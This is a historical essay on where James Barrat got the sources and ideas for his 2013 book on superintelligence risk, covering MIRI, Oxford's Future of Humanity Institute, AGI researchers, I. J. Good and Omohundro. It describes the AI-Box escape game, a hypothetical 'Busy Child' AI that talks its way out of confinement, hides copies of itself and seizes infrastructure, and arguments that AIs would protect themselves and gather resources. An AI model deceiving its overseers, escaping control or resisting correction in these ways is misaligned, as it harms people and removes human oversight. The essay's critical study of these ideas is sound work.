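# The sources behind the first journalistic books on superintelligence risk, 2013–2015

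## The books, and the study of AI risk in 2013

*Our Final Invention*, by the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat, was the first book in which a journalist argued that superintelligent AI could end humanity. Thomas Dunne Books published it in New York in October 2013 and in paperback in 2015. Barrat, who was not a computer scientist, based the book on interviews with people who worked on AI or worried about it, and several of its chapter titles ("The intelligence explosion", "The law of accelerating returns", "A hard takeoff") were other people's terms. Many of his main ideas came from a small group around a Californian nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, and from researchers who were trying to build machines with general intelligence. The scientists who were then making deep learning work, the method behind most AI progress since, hardly appear in the book.

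Other journalists covered the subject over the next two years. John Markoff of the *New York Times* touched on it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), and Raffi Khatchadourian wrote a long *New Yorker* article about the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom published his own book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, counted Barrat's book among the "journalistic books" that preceded Bostrom's, and judged Bostrom's more rigorous and comprehensive than any of the earlier writing. Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, credited Bostrom with a framework and a vocabulary that both sides of the debate could use, and Barrat with asking who would want to build such machines and why. Unlike a philosopher, who has to defend his own argument, reporters rely mostly on other people's expertise, so much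 depends on which sources they choose.

### The terms

Nearly every AI system in use in 2013 did one job, such as playing chess or searching the web. The risk researcher Seth Baum reviewed Barrat's book on a *Scientific American* blog. His review, *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?*, contrasts narrow AI, the usual term for such systems, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across many domains, possibly including the design of better AI. No such machine existed. Superintelligence, which Barrat abbreviates to ASI, means a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

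The idea of an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, connects AGI to superintelligence. If a machine can design machines better than people can, it can design a better designer, which can then design one better still. People who expect this to take hours or days call it a hard takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, coined the term Friendly AI for a system whose goals would stay good for humans throughout such a process.

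These terms describe what a machine might do, whereas deep learning is a method of training artificial neural networks that have many layers. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Engineers train the network by running batches of examples through it and shifting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The network gets its rules from the data instead of from a programmer.

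Researchers had worked on such networks for decades without persuading most of their colleagues. That changed in the autumn of 2012 with ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto network was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%. The leading entrants were usually separated by small margins, so a lead of eleven points was startling. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks. Barrat's book came out about a year after the contest.

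### The AI-risk circle

A reporter writing about dangerous AI in those years could have approached any of three communities. The smallest consisted of people who studied the danger itself.

Its American centre was the Singularity Institute, which was founded in July 2000, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For most of its history, the institute worked as much on building a movement as on research. It joined the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel in founding the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that first met at Stanford in 2006. About 25 speakers appeared over two days, and MIRI's page on the event, *Singularity Summit*, put the usual audience at more than 800. Outside reports roughly agree. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people in New York that October, at $498 for a weekend ticket, while Mic's *Human Immortality*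 put attendance at the 2012 meeting in San Francisco at "several hundred".

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name so that the public would stop confusing the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had warned against any name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and that the new one suited its turn toward technical work. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. When *Our Final Invention* came out, nine months after the renaming, the organisation it described had spent most of its history doing something closer to advocacy than to research.

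The research side was tiny. According to MIRI (2013), the institute's first research workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, a Berkeley student named Paul Christiano, and two people from Google. In April 2014, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reported three full-time researchers. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show that it spent $1,314,099 in 2012 and $702,093 in 2013. Revenue rose slightly, to $1.72 million, so the drop in spending does not mean that the institute was failing. It had shed the Summit and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation it had been incubating.

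The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and the university closed in April 2024, was the academic counterpart. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving members, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its main funder, the Oxford Martin School, gave £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or around £200,000 a year. AI became a central subject only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss) in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety, and received another £1.2 million from the Martin School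 for 2012 to 2014.

In 2013, about half a dozen people in the world were paid to work mainly on the danger from superintelligent AI, counting Bostrom, Armstrong, Dewey and MIRI's three researchers. A diligent reporter could have interviewed them all in two weeks. The count is rough and leaves out part-timers, advisers and scholars elsewhere, but even twice as many people would have been a small group.

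They also knew one another well. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong all spoke at Summits. The blog *Overcoming Bias*, which the Oxford institute launched in 2006, carried many of Yudkowsky's essays and led to the forum *LessWrong*. Many of MIRI's larger donors came from the same circles. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first come across it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's posts on those two sites, and four more named his Harry Potter fan fiction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spoken at the two previous Summits, gave $100,000 that year. Thiel gave $250,000, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave currency worth $525,000. MIRI admitted that it was "very difficult" to win donors who had not already spent time around these ideas and communities.

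### The AGI researchers

A second community, the AGI researchers, wanted to build what the AI-risk circle feared. By their account, AI researchers had set out in the 1950s to make thinking machines and had then settled for useful programs. The AGI researchers wanted to return to the original goal, and the AGI Conference described its meetings as the only major series devoted wholly to human-level general intelligence and beyond.

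The AGI conference series was small. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* lists 49 accepted papers for the first meeting, in 2008. For the second, in 2009, the organisers told readers of the Logic List, an academic mailing list, that they would cap registration at 150. They received 67 submissions and accepted 33 as full papers, according to Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), the proceedings of the fifth meeting, contains 34 full papers from 80 submissions. Still, Google hosted the 2011 conference at its headquarters, so the field had some support in industry.

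The AGI researchers and the AI-risk circle overlapped a good deal. Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, chaired the AGI conference series while advising the Singularity Institute, as Dambrot (2011) noted when interviewing him. He also spoke at four Summits in a row. At the first AGI conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. When the conference was held in Oxford in December 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute helped organise its second half, two days on the risks and impacts of AGI. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) announced those two days as part of the same conference. The two communities differed mostly in temperament, and the builders tended to expect that things would go well.

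### Mainstream AI and machine learning

The rest of the AI field was much larger and met elsewhere. The best single measure of its size is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented their ImageNet paper in December 2012, the same month as the AGI meeting in Oxford. NeurIPS (2024) gives attendance as 1,676 in 2012 and 1,994 in 2013. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 1,397 submissions for 2012, about seventeen times as many as the AGI conference received. Vision, language and robotics had large meetings of their own. Even so, the mainstream field of 2013 was small by later standards. NeurIPS registration had reached about 26,400 by 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025).

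Few people in this larger field thought much about superintelligence. Baum, an unpaid adviser to MIRI, had reason to give a more favorable account, but he wrote in Scientific American that "most AI researchers dismiss the idea of an AI takeover" and that AGI was a small branch of the discipline.

The proportions were quite different by audience, though. The Summit drew about half as many people as NIPS, and they came to hear about the far future in plain language. Some of its speakers came from established AI research. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, appeared in 2007 and 2012, the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007, and the neural-network pioneer Terry Sejnowski in 2010, the same year as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were then founding the AI company DeepMind. A newcomer could easily have taken the Singularity Institute for one of the main institutions of AI, although it had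 about as many full-time researchers as one professor's laboratory.

### How sources shape a story

Sociologists have studied for decades how reporters get their sources. Herbert Gans based *Deciding What's News* (1979) on long observation inside CBS, NBC, *Newsweek* and *Time*. He compared reporters and sources to dancers, either of whom can lead, and concluded that the sources usually do. Reporters favoured people who wanted to talk, had some power, could supply usable material and were close to them, both socially and geographically. They were also likely to return to people who had been helpful before.

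Apart from power, the AI-risk circle fits that description very well. Its members wanted publicity for their cause, ran a public conference, wrote for general readers and had spent years on the question a reporter would ask. A vision researcher in Toronto with a paper on photographs had no particular reason to discuss human extinction with a filmmaker. Gans, however, was observing journalists with daily and weekly deadlines, and an author with years to spend has less excuse for relying on the nearest sources. But such an author also has time to follow one introduction to the next, and in a community this close-knit, those introductions would tend to lead to other members.

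Science reporters can seldom check a technical claim, so they have to judge the person making it. In *Selectivity of Sources* (1981), R. Gordon Shepherd compared press coverage of marijuana's health effects with the scientific literature. The press tended to quote administrators and well-known names, who looked like authorities to people outside the field, rather than the scientists who had done the research. Shepherd could draw on a large body of research, but in 2013 there was almost none on superintelligence. It was also debatable whether the relevant experts were people who had thought hard about hypothetical machines or people who built existing ones.

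A reporter who asks his existing sources who counts as an expert gets their answer, along with their concepts and their facts, some of them unpublished and hard to confirm. A writer who has picked up the phrase "intelligence explosion", for example, will naturally ask how fast the explosion will go, and may not ask whether there will be one at all. Relying on a few connected people for facts, concepts and the judgement of who is an expert is source dependence. It need not produce a false story, since a small circle can be right when a large profession is wrong. But in 2013 opinion differed from one community to another. The AI-risk circle was alarmed, the AGI researchers were divided (as Baum had found in a 2009 survey), and most of the mainstream was dismissive, so a writer's choice of whom to ask first partly determined the answer he would get.

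## How James Barrat found his sources, and who they were

Barrat met his first AI sources in 2000, when he interviewed Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke for a documentary about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013). Clarke had written the screenplay with Kubrick, Kurzweil had recently published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Brooks ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None of the three came from the AI-risk circle, which hardly existed yet.

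Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. The website Science Book a Day interviewed Barrat in November 2013 and printed some of what his sources had told him. Kurzweil said there would be no "alien invasion of robots coming over the hill", because people would be making the robots themselves. Clarke, at home in Sri Lanka, said "intelligence will win out" and thought it only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind.

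Clarke's answer became the book's origin story, but Barrat's account of it has changed over time. In the 2013 interview, Barrat said, as his own thought, that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, and that anything smarter will steer it instead. By 2017, in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*, he was attributing this thought to Clarke, with the caveat that Clarke had said "something like this". In 2026, on the radio programme recorded in WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, he dropped the caveat. Clarke may well have said both this and the blunter answer. The blunter answer is still safer to quote, though it is a novelist's hunch, given without an argument.

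Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the Singularity, writes that the Clarke interview completely changed Barrat's views. If so, the change took about ten years to lead to a book. Barrat spent much of that decade making films on other subjects, including the Gospel of Judas, the tomb of King Herod and the underwater caves of the Bahamas. He told WXXI that he started *Our Final Invention* in 2009 or 2010 and first meant it as a kind of celebration. He had been reading Kurzweil, and he thought of the internet as a giant brain with an emerging intelligence of its own. Then he noticed that experts giving lectures would talk about AI for 45 or 50 minutes and mention in the last five that it might get out of control. He remembers calling this the "five minute problem" in the book, but the e-book service Perlego lists the second chapter as "The Two-Minute Problem", so his later recollections should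 be treated with some care.

Barrat told an audience in 2013 that the writing took two years, and details in the text help to date it. The first chapter, *The Busy Child*, gives the number of humans as 6.9 billion, which was right for 2010. Another passage, which readers posted to Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, uses the iPad 2, released in March 2011, as its example of a new device. Barrat probably did most of his interviewing between 2009 and 2012, so he had presumably found nearly all the people in the book before the ImageNet result came out.

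### The network of strangers

In the book's introduction, Barrat writes that he next found a "network of strangers" on the internet, including scientists, entrepreneurs, programmers and bloggers in North America, Europe and India. They shared his doubts about whether anyone could develop advanced AI safely. They read the literature and worked out their arguments alone or in twos and threes. Later he got to know a better-informed set of thinkers and a few small organisations that worked on the problem full time.

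Social scientists call this way of finding people snowball sampling, in which each contact leads the researcher to the next. It works well for a small, scattered group that nobody has listed, such as the people who worried about superintelligence in 2010. In his Scientific American review, Baum wrote that the argument had so far hardly left science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". A reporter with no academic connections would have had trouble finding these people any other way.

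The method is much worse at showing how common an opinion is, since introductions tend to stay within the group. Barrat's sample was also skewed from the start, because the strangers had found one another through their shared worry. To learn what the rest of the AI field thought, he would have had to start a second chain of introductions outside that group.

Barrat did have the beginnings of a network of sources in Brooks, who knew academic robotics very well and was optimistic about intelligent machines. Introductions from Brooks would have led him to professional robot builders, most of whom would probably have found the subject of human extinction rather odd. However, a rumour set the book's direction.

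### The AI-Box Experiment

A friend told Barrat about a lone genius who had played the part of an imprisoned AI and bet against millionaires that he could talk his way out. Barrat followed the rumour to a page on the website of the Singularity Institute, which he had not known existed. He tells the story in his third chapter, part of which *Greater Kashmir*, a newspaper in Indian-administered Kashmir, reprinted as "Looking into the Future".

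Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the AI-Box Experiment, a game, in 2002 to answer an objection he kept hearing. People asked why a potentially dangerous superintelligent machine couldn't be run on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky replied that a mind so much cleverer than a human one would persuade somebody to let it out. People usually responded that no text could persuade a person who had firmly decided against it, so Yudkowsky offered to play the machine himself.

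One player takes the part of the AI and the other the part of the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Within the game, the AI player may argue, plead, lie and promise cures for cancer, but may not offer real money or favours, apart from a stake that the players agree in advance. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper actually chooses to release it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count.

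Afterwards the players announce the outcome but keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky insisted on this because he expected anyone who read a transcript to say they would have handled it differently. But the secrecy also means that nobody outside the channel can tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to a brilliant argument, to boredom or to something peculiar to that one person.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in, and both let him out. He wrote down the detailed rules only after the second game, but says he had followed them in both. Strangers then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into opening the box. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped there because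 he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

Barrat got the facts from Yudkowsky by e-mail and corrected his friend's version. The bets had been for thousands of dollars at most, not the millions rumoured, and the "AI" had won three of only five games. Barrat concluded that it usually got out, but that "it wasn't a blowout".

This is good, deflating journalism, and the numbers match what Yudkowsky had already written in public. He won three of the five games, including both of those with trivial stakes, which he played against people who sincerely believed that no machine could persuade them. When gatekeepers had thousands of dollars to lose, he won only one game of three. The money may have made them more determined, or the later players may have been a different sort of person, but five games are too few to tell. Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal evidence. They do counter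 the narrow claim that no human could ever change a determined gatekeeper's mind, but they cannot measure how persuasive a superintelligence would be. A company guarding a real one would also presumably have more at stake than the players in the low-stakes games.

Barrat relied on Yudkowsky, who had played in every game, to confirm the story about himself. Russell's and McFadzean's names had been public for years, and a call to either would have given Barrat a second witness, even one sworn to secrecy about the conversation. Relying on Yudkowsky made no difference to the facts in this instance. He was candid about his losses, which may be why Barrat came to trust him.

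Yudkowsky's only hint about his method is that there was no special trick and he "just did it the hard way". Barrat's fourth chapter is called "The Hard Way".

### The visit to Michael Vassar

Some of the rumour was true. Yudkowsky was reclusive, sparing with his time and secretive about where he lived. Barrat therefore invited himself to the home of Michael Vassar, the institute's president, partly in the hope that their talk would help him meet Yudkowsky. He writes that he also went because he was "pleased and amazed" to find a nonprofit fighting the dangers of AI, and intelligent young people devoting their lives to the work.

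Barrat met Vassar in Vassar's high-rise flat in San Francisco, which had a view of the Bay Bridge. Vassar, whose institute had only a handful of staff, told him that people should try to develop AGI, but with far more caution than they would use with Ebola or plutonium. Barrat opens the chapter with this remark.

Vassar, who was the institute's president when Barrat interviewed him, had come to the institute through Yudkowsky's writing, as had Barrat and many of its backers. He had degrees in biochemistry and business and had co-founded Sir Groovy, a company that matched music from independent labels with film and television producers. He was thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003, when he met Yudkowsky after reading him online for years and decided that AI was the more urgent threat.

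Barrat knew that some people thought of the institute as an apocalyptic techno-cult, and he raised this with Vassar. Vassar smiled and said that those who came to work there were "the opposite of joiners", and that they had usually recognised the danger before they heard of the institute. That is a fair reply, but to test it a reporter would have needed to ask someone who had looked into the institute and decided not to get involved.

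The visit must have taken place between 2009, when Vassar became president, and around the beginning of 2012, when he left. Macmillan's page for the book lists him as a former president, but in the chapter Barrat describes him as still in office. Barrat also calls the organisation MIRI, a name it took about a year after Vassar left, and says it runs the Singularity Summit, which it had sold by then. He seems to have updated the name in an older draft without changing the rest.

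### Who the named sources were

The table is partial, so proportions calculated from it would be unreliable. It gives the closest contact with each person that Barrat's chapters and interviews establish, so he may also have spoken to people listed as "quoted from print." Affiliations date from about 2010 to 2013 unless the row gives another date.

| Person | Affiliation | Tie to the AI-risk circle or the AGI researchers | How Barrat used them | Date of contact or text |
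|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author; Google from December 2012 | Co-founder of the Singularity Summit | Interviewed for a film | 2000 |
| Rodney Brooks | MIT (2000); robotics entrepreneur | Neither; spoke at the 2007 Summit | Interviewed for a film | 2000 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Science fiction writer; died in 2008 | Neither | Interviewed for a film | 2000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow, Singularity Institute/MIRI | Centre of the AI-risk circle | Exchanged e-mails; also quoted | About 2009–2012 |
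| Michael Vassar | President, Singularity Institute | AI-risk circle | Interviewed at home | Between 2009 and early 2012 |
| Steve Omohundro | Founder of Self-Aware Systems | Both | Quoted from a paper | Paper of 2007 |
| Ben Goertzel | OpenCog and Novamente | Leading AGI researcher; adviser to the institute | Probably interviewed | While Barrat was writing |
| Nick Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Centre of the AI-risk circle | Quoted from print | Essay of 2003 |
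| Peter Norvig | Director of research, Google | Neither; spoke at two Summits | Quoted; setting unclear | Unknown |
| Richard Granger | Neuroscientist, Dartmouth College | No close tie known | Cited; form of contact unclear | Unknown |
| Vernor Vinge | Computer scientist and novelist | Popularised the idea of the Singularity | Quoted from print | Essay of 1993 |
| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Numenta | Neither; hoped to reach AGI by copying the brain | Mentioned | None known |
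| Leslie Pendleton | Virginia Tech; formerly I. J. Good's assistant | Neither | Interviewed in Blacksburg | After April 2009 |
| Golde Holtzman | Statistician, Virginia Tech | Neither | Interviewed in Blacksburg | After April 2009 |

The three sentences by Nick Bostrom that Barrat quotes in his first chapter come word for word from an essay on the ethics of advanced AI that Bostrom published in 2003. Readers could easily think the two men had spoken, because Barrat introduces the block quotation with "Oxford University ethicist Nick Bostrom puts it like this". The wording suggests a written source, since people do not say in conversation that anthropomorphising superintelligence is "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

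The next paragraph of the chapter also follows the essay, paraphrasing it with the attribution "Bostrom says." Bostrom goes on to list the unusual features of superintelligence, starting with the ideas that it may be the last invention humans ever need to make and that it would speed up all other technology. Barrat writes that superintelligence would "invent the inventions" and set the pace of progress. Nothing in Barrat's accounts of his reporting points to an interview with Bostrom, so he probably relied on Bostrom's published work. That is a proper way to use a source, and a ten-year-old essay may be a better guide to a philosopher's thinking than a half-hour phone call. But it means Barrat did not get Bostrom's views as they stood in 2012, when Bostrom was well into writing *Superintelligence*.

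It is less clear whether Barrat interviewed Omohundro. He quotes Omohundro's paper "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" and elsewhere reports his views with "Omohundro says", which could refer to either his writing or a conversation. Omohundro was clearly important to the book, though. Barrat told WXXI that he had not originated most of its ideas, and he went on to credit two people, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. He thought Omohundro should be a household name.

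Barrat very likely met Goertzel. He describes Goertzel as dividing his time between Hong Kong and Rockville, Maryland, which sounds like something a reporter would note when trying to arrange a meeting. In 2017 he recalled that Goertzel had talked, while the book was in progress, about AI's need for a technical breakthrough. Norvig appears in the book denying that Google had an AGI project, as the Bayesian Investor Blog's review of the book (2014) noted.

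Some of these people also influenced Barrat's picture of the industry. In the first chapter he names seven organisations where developers hoped to build human-level intelligence: Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Novamente, Goertzel's company, and Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's, were both tiny. Someone who had spent his time among AGI researchers would know them well and might think it reasonable to list them with Google, but a computer scientist from outside that community would probably have found the grouping baffling.

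Barrat's coverage could look complete if one counted only people working on AGI. A reviewer for *Reason* wrote that he had talked to "all the significant American players" in the effort to create self-improving AGI. This may have been true, since few people described their work in those terms. *Science News* described the book more broadly, as recounting discussions with scientists and engineers who were developing ever more complex AI. Its readers had no way of knowing that the book left out most people who fit that description.

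Barrat sometimes spoke as if his interviewees represented AI researchers in general. When Science Book a Day asked in November 2013 how AI researchers had received the book, he replied that he had interviewed a lot of them and "they're behind it", because they knew the safety issues better than anyone. This oversimplifies his interviewees' views, since Goertzel and Kurzweil were both far more hopeful than he was. If he meant AI researchers in general, his answer also conflicts with Baum's judgement that most were dismissive.

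A poll Barrat described to Mountain Beltway has the same difficulty. He had asked some "AI makers" when AGI would arrive, and their mean answer was 2045. A few said 2100, and fewer said never. He did not say how many he had asked, and the phrase "AI makers" doesn't show where he found them. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence will tend to think it achievable and to hope it arrives within their own careers, so polling them should give earlier dates than polling people at a computer vision conference.

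None of this was due to a lack of research. The ECU library catalog lists 42 pages of references (269 to 310) and an index. John Walker, a veteran programmer who had started out deeply suspicious of anything called artificial intelligence, reviewed the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) and found it well researched and extensively documented. He caught a few slips, such as "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but none that he thought damaged the argument. A determined reader could have used the notes to trace much of the book to its sources, but not to identify people or papers that Barrat hadn't used.

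### Reporting outside the circle

In the introduction, Barrat writes that he also spoke with people who made AI for robots, web search, data mining, and voice and face recognition, with chief technology officers of AI companies, and with technical advisers to classified US Defense Department projects. He does not name them there.

These conversations are evidence against the idea that he heard only from the AI-risk circle, but it is hard to judge how strong, because without names nobody can tell who the engineers were, what they worked on or how Barrat worded his questions. He reports that every one of them expected machines, or humans with machine-boosted intelligence, to make all the important decisions in the future. Such agreement among search engineers, executives and military advisers is surprising, but less so if they meant something mild, such as software that approves loans and routes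 aircraft. They could have expected that and still thought it silly to worry about human extinction.

Barrat did his best independent reporting in Blacksburg, Virginia, where I. J. Good had taught statistics from 1967. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion was a founding text for the AI-risk circle, whose members constantly quoted one paragraph of it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book's seventh chapter, Barrat explains that he wanted to know how Good had come by the idea and whether such an explosion was possible. Good had died in April 2009, so Barrat drove to Virginia Tech to talk to his friends.

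Barrat noticed that nearly everyone who cited Good's paper left out its opening sentence, which claims that the survival of mankind depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good had worked alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where he helped break German codes with some of the first electronic computers. Barrat guessed that, having seen machines help save his country, Good might have expected smarter ones to save the world. He therefore classed Good with optimists such as Kurzweil.

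Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician and old friend of Good's, showed Barrat Good's former office. He told Barrat that three subjects stirred Good's feelings: the war, the Holocaust and the treatment of Turing, whom a British court had convicted in 1952 for a homosexual relationship. Leslie Pendleton had become Good's assistant in 1980, after he had gone through ten secretaries in thirteen years, and she looked after his affairs until he died. When Barrat asked her whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion, she said that he had changed his mind about it, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more.

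On Barrat's last day in town, Pendleton remembered that the IEEE Computer Society had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and asked him for a biography. Good wrote a playful one in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thought Pendleton was probably the only person who knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy with some other papers he had asked for, and he read it in his car.

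In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War. He now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

Barrat got Good's note from outside the AI-risk circle. After Good's death, he travelled to a university town, talked to Good's friends and waited while one of them searched her memory and her files. The note is also evidence that a person could reach the circle's conclusion without its help. Good wrote it two years before the Singularity Institute existed, and his reasoning differed from the argument Barrat later took from Omohundro. Good thought no nation would dare to stop while its rivals kept going, whereas Omohundro's argument concerns what a machine would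 do in pursuit of almost any goal.

Barrat's choice of Good as a subject was less independent. He went to Blacksburg because the people he had been reading and interviewing treated the intelligence explosion as the idea from which the rest followed. He would have written a different chapter if he had spent those days in Toronto or Montreal, where researchers were training neural networks. The chapter does discuss neural networks, though. Barrat had found a 1996 interview in which Good traced his interest in intelligent machines to neural networks and to the Perceptron, an early learning machine that IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960. Barrat gives a short, clear account of how such networks learn and calls them a heavyweight of modern AI.

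Barrat made some factual errors where he wasn't relying on his usual advisers. He places Frank Rosenblatt, the Perceptron's inventor, at MIT, but Rosenblatt worked at Cornell. He also says Good was born in 1915 and died in 2009 at ninety-two, which is inconsistent, as Good was born in December 1916. A historian would have caught these errors, but they do not affect the note.

Barrat's interpretation of the note is a more serious matter. Good, who was 81 and summing up his life with some humour, wrote that he "now suspects" one word should replace another. But in the opening chapter, Barrat tells readers that Good "eventually changed his mind and concluded superintelligence itself was our greatest threat", many pages before they meet Pendleton or see the note's text.

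## What the sources supplied: the book's ideas traced to their authors

Barrat put most of his borrowed ideas into the opening chapter of *Our Final Invention*, as a story about an imaginary machine called the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes, growing 3% more intelligent each time. Its makers foresee the danger and have disconnected it from the internet. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. It then talks or tricks its way out, hides copies of itself around the world, seizes electricity and water supplies, and builds microscopic machines that take the planet apart for raw material, killing everyone without malice.

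In the first chapter, Barrat credits the idea of runaway improvement to I. J. Good, and a warning about treating machines as people to Nick Bostrom. He attributes Steve Omohundro's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments only to "AI theorists" and "scientists", although he later credited the two men with most of the book's ideas. He was not hiding them, since he discusses both by name later in the book. But someone who read only the first chapter, which the publisher gave away as a sample, would think the arguments were the opinion of a profession, when the one about a machine's motives came mainly from one man.

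### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965) predicted the intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

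Barrat is too generous when he calls Good's argument a "simple and elegant proof". Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 1% better, which designs one 0.1% better. Each machine has designed a better one, as Good said it could, but there has been no intelligence explosion. His premises make further improvement likely, but not necessarily large or fast. A smaller gap is that Good compares the machine with any single person. Thousands of people design a modern computer, so a machine that outdid each of them might still be slower than all of them together, at least until somebody could afford to run many copies.

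Barrat's opening chapter also combines Good's machine with a self-editing program and credits Good with both. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. That forecast doesn't require a program to edit itself. The self-editing program is much closer to the AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008, which rewrites its own cognitive algorithms.

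Barrat quoted Good more carefully than most writers. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat included this condition and pointed out that Good was leaving even the method of control to the machine. He thought that writers almost always dropped the condition, but Vernor Vinge had kept it in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Barrat's published extract on Good omits this forecast, which would have helped readers decide how far to trust Good's sense of timing.

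Good had thought about a bad ending much earlier than Barrat's account of him suggests. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) described an "explosion" in machine design that might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome depended on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, a rudimentary version of what Yudkowsky later called Friendly AI. Barrat, relying on the 1998 note, presents Good as an optimist who became a pessimist late in life. The lecture makes the change look less dramatic, since Good had seen both outcomes from the start and apparently revised his view of which was more likely.

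### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Good explained how a machine might become very capable, but he gave no reason to think it would be dangerous. Barrat went to Omohundro for one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro set out to refute the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk at the first AGI conference, used a chess-playing robot as his example. He began by defining an intelligent system simply as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He didn't care what the goal was, or whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

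A chess robot that makes its own algorithms more efficient will play better for the rest of its existence, so self-improvement is among the most valuable things it can do. It is also among the riskiest, because a careless change might alter the robot's goal, and everything it did afterwards would then fail by the standard of its current goal. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to make its goal explicit.

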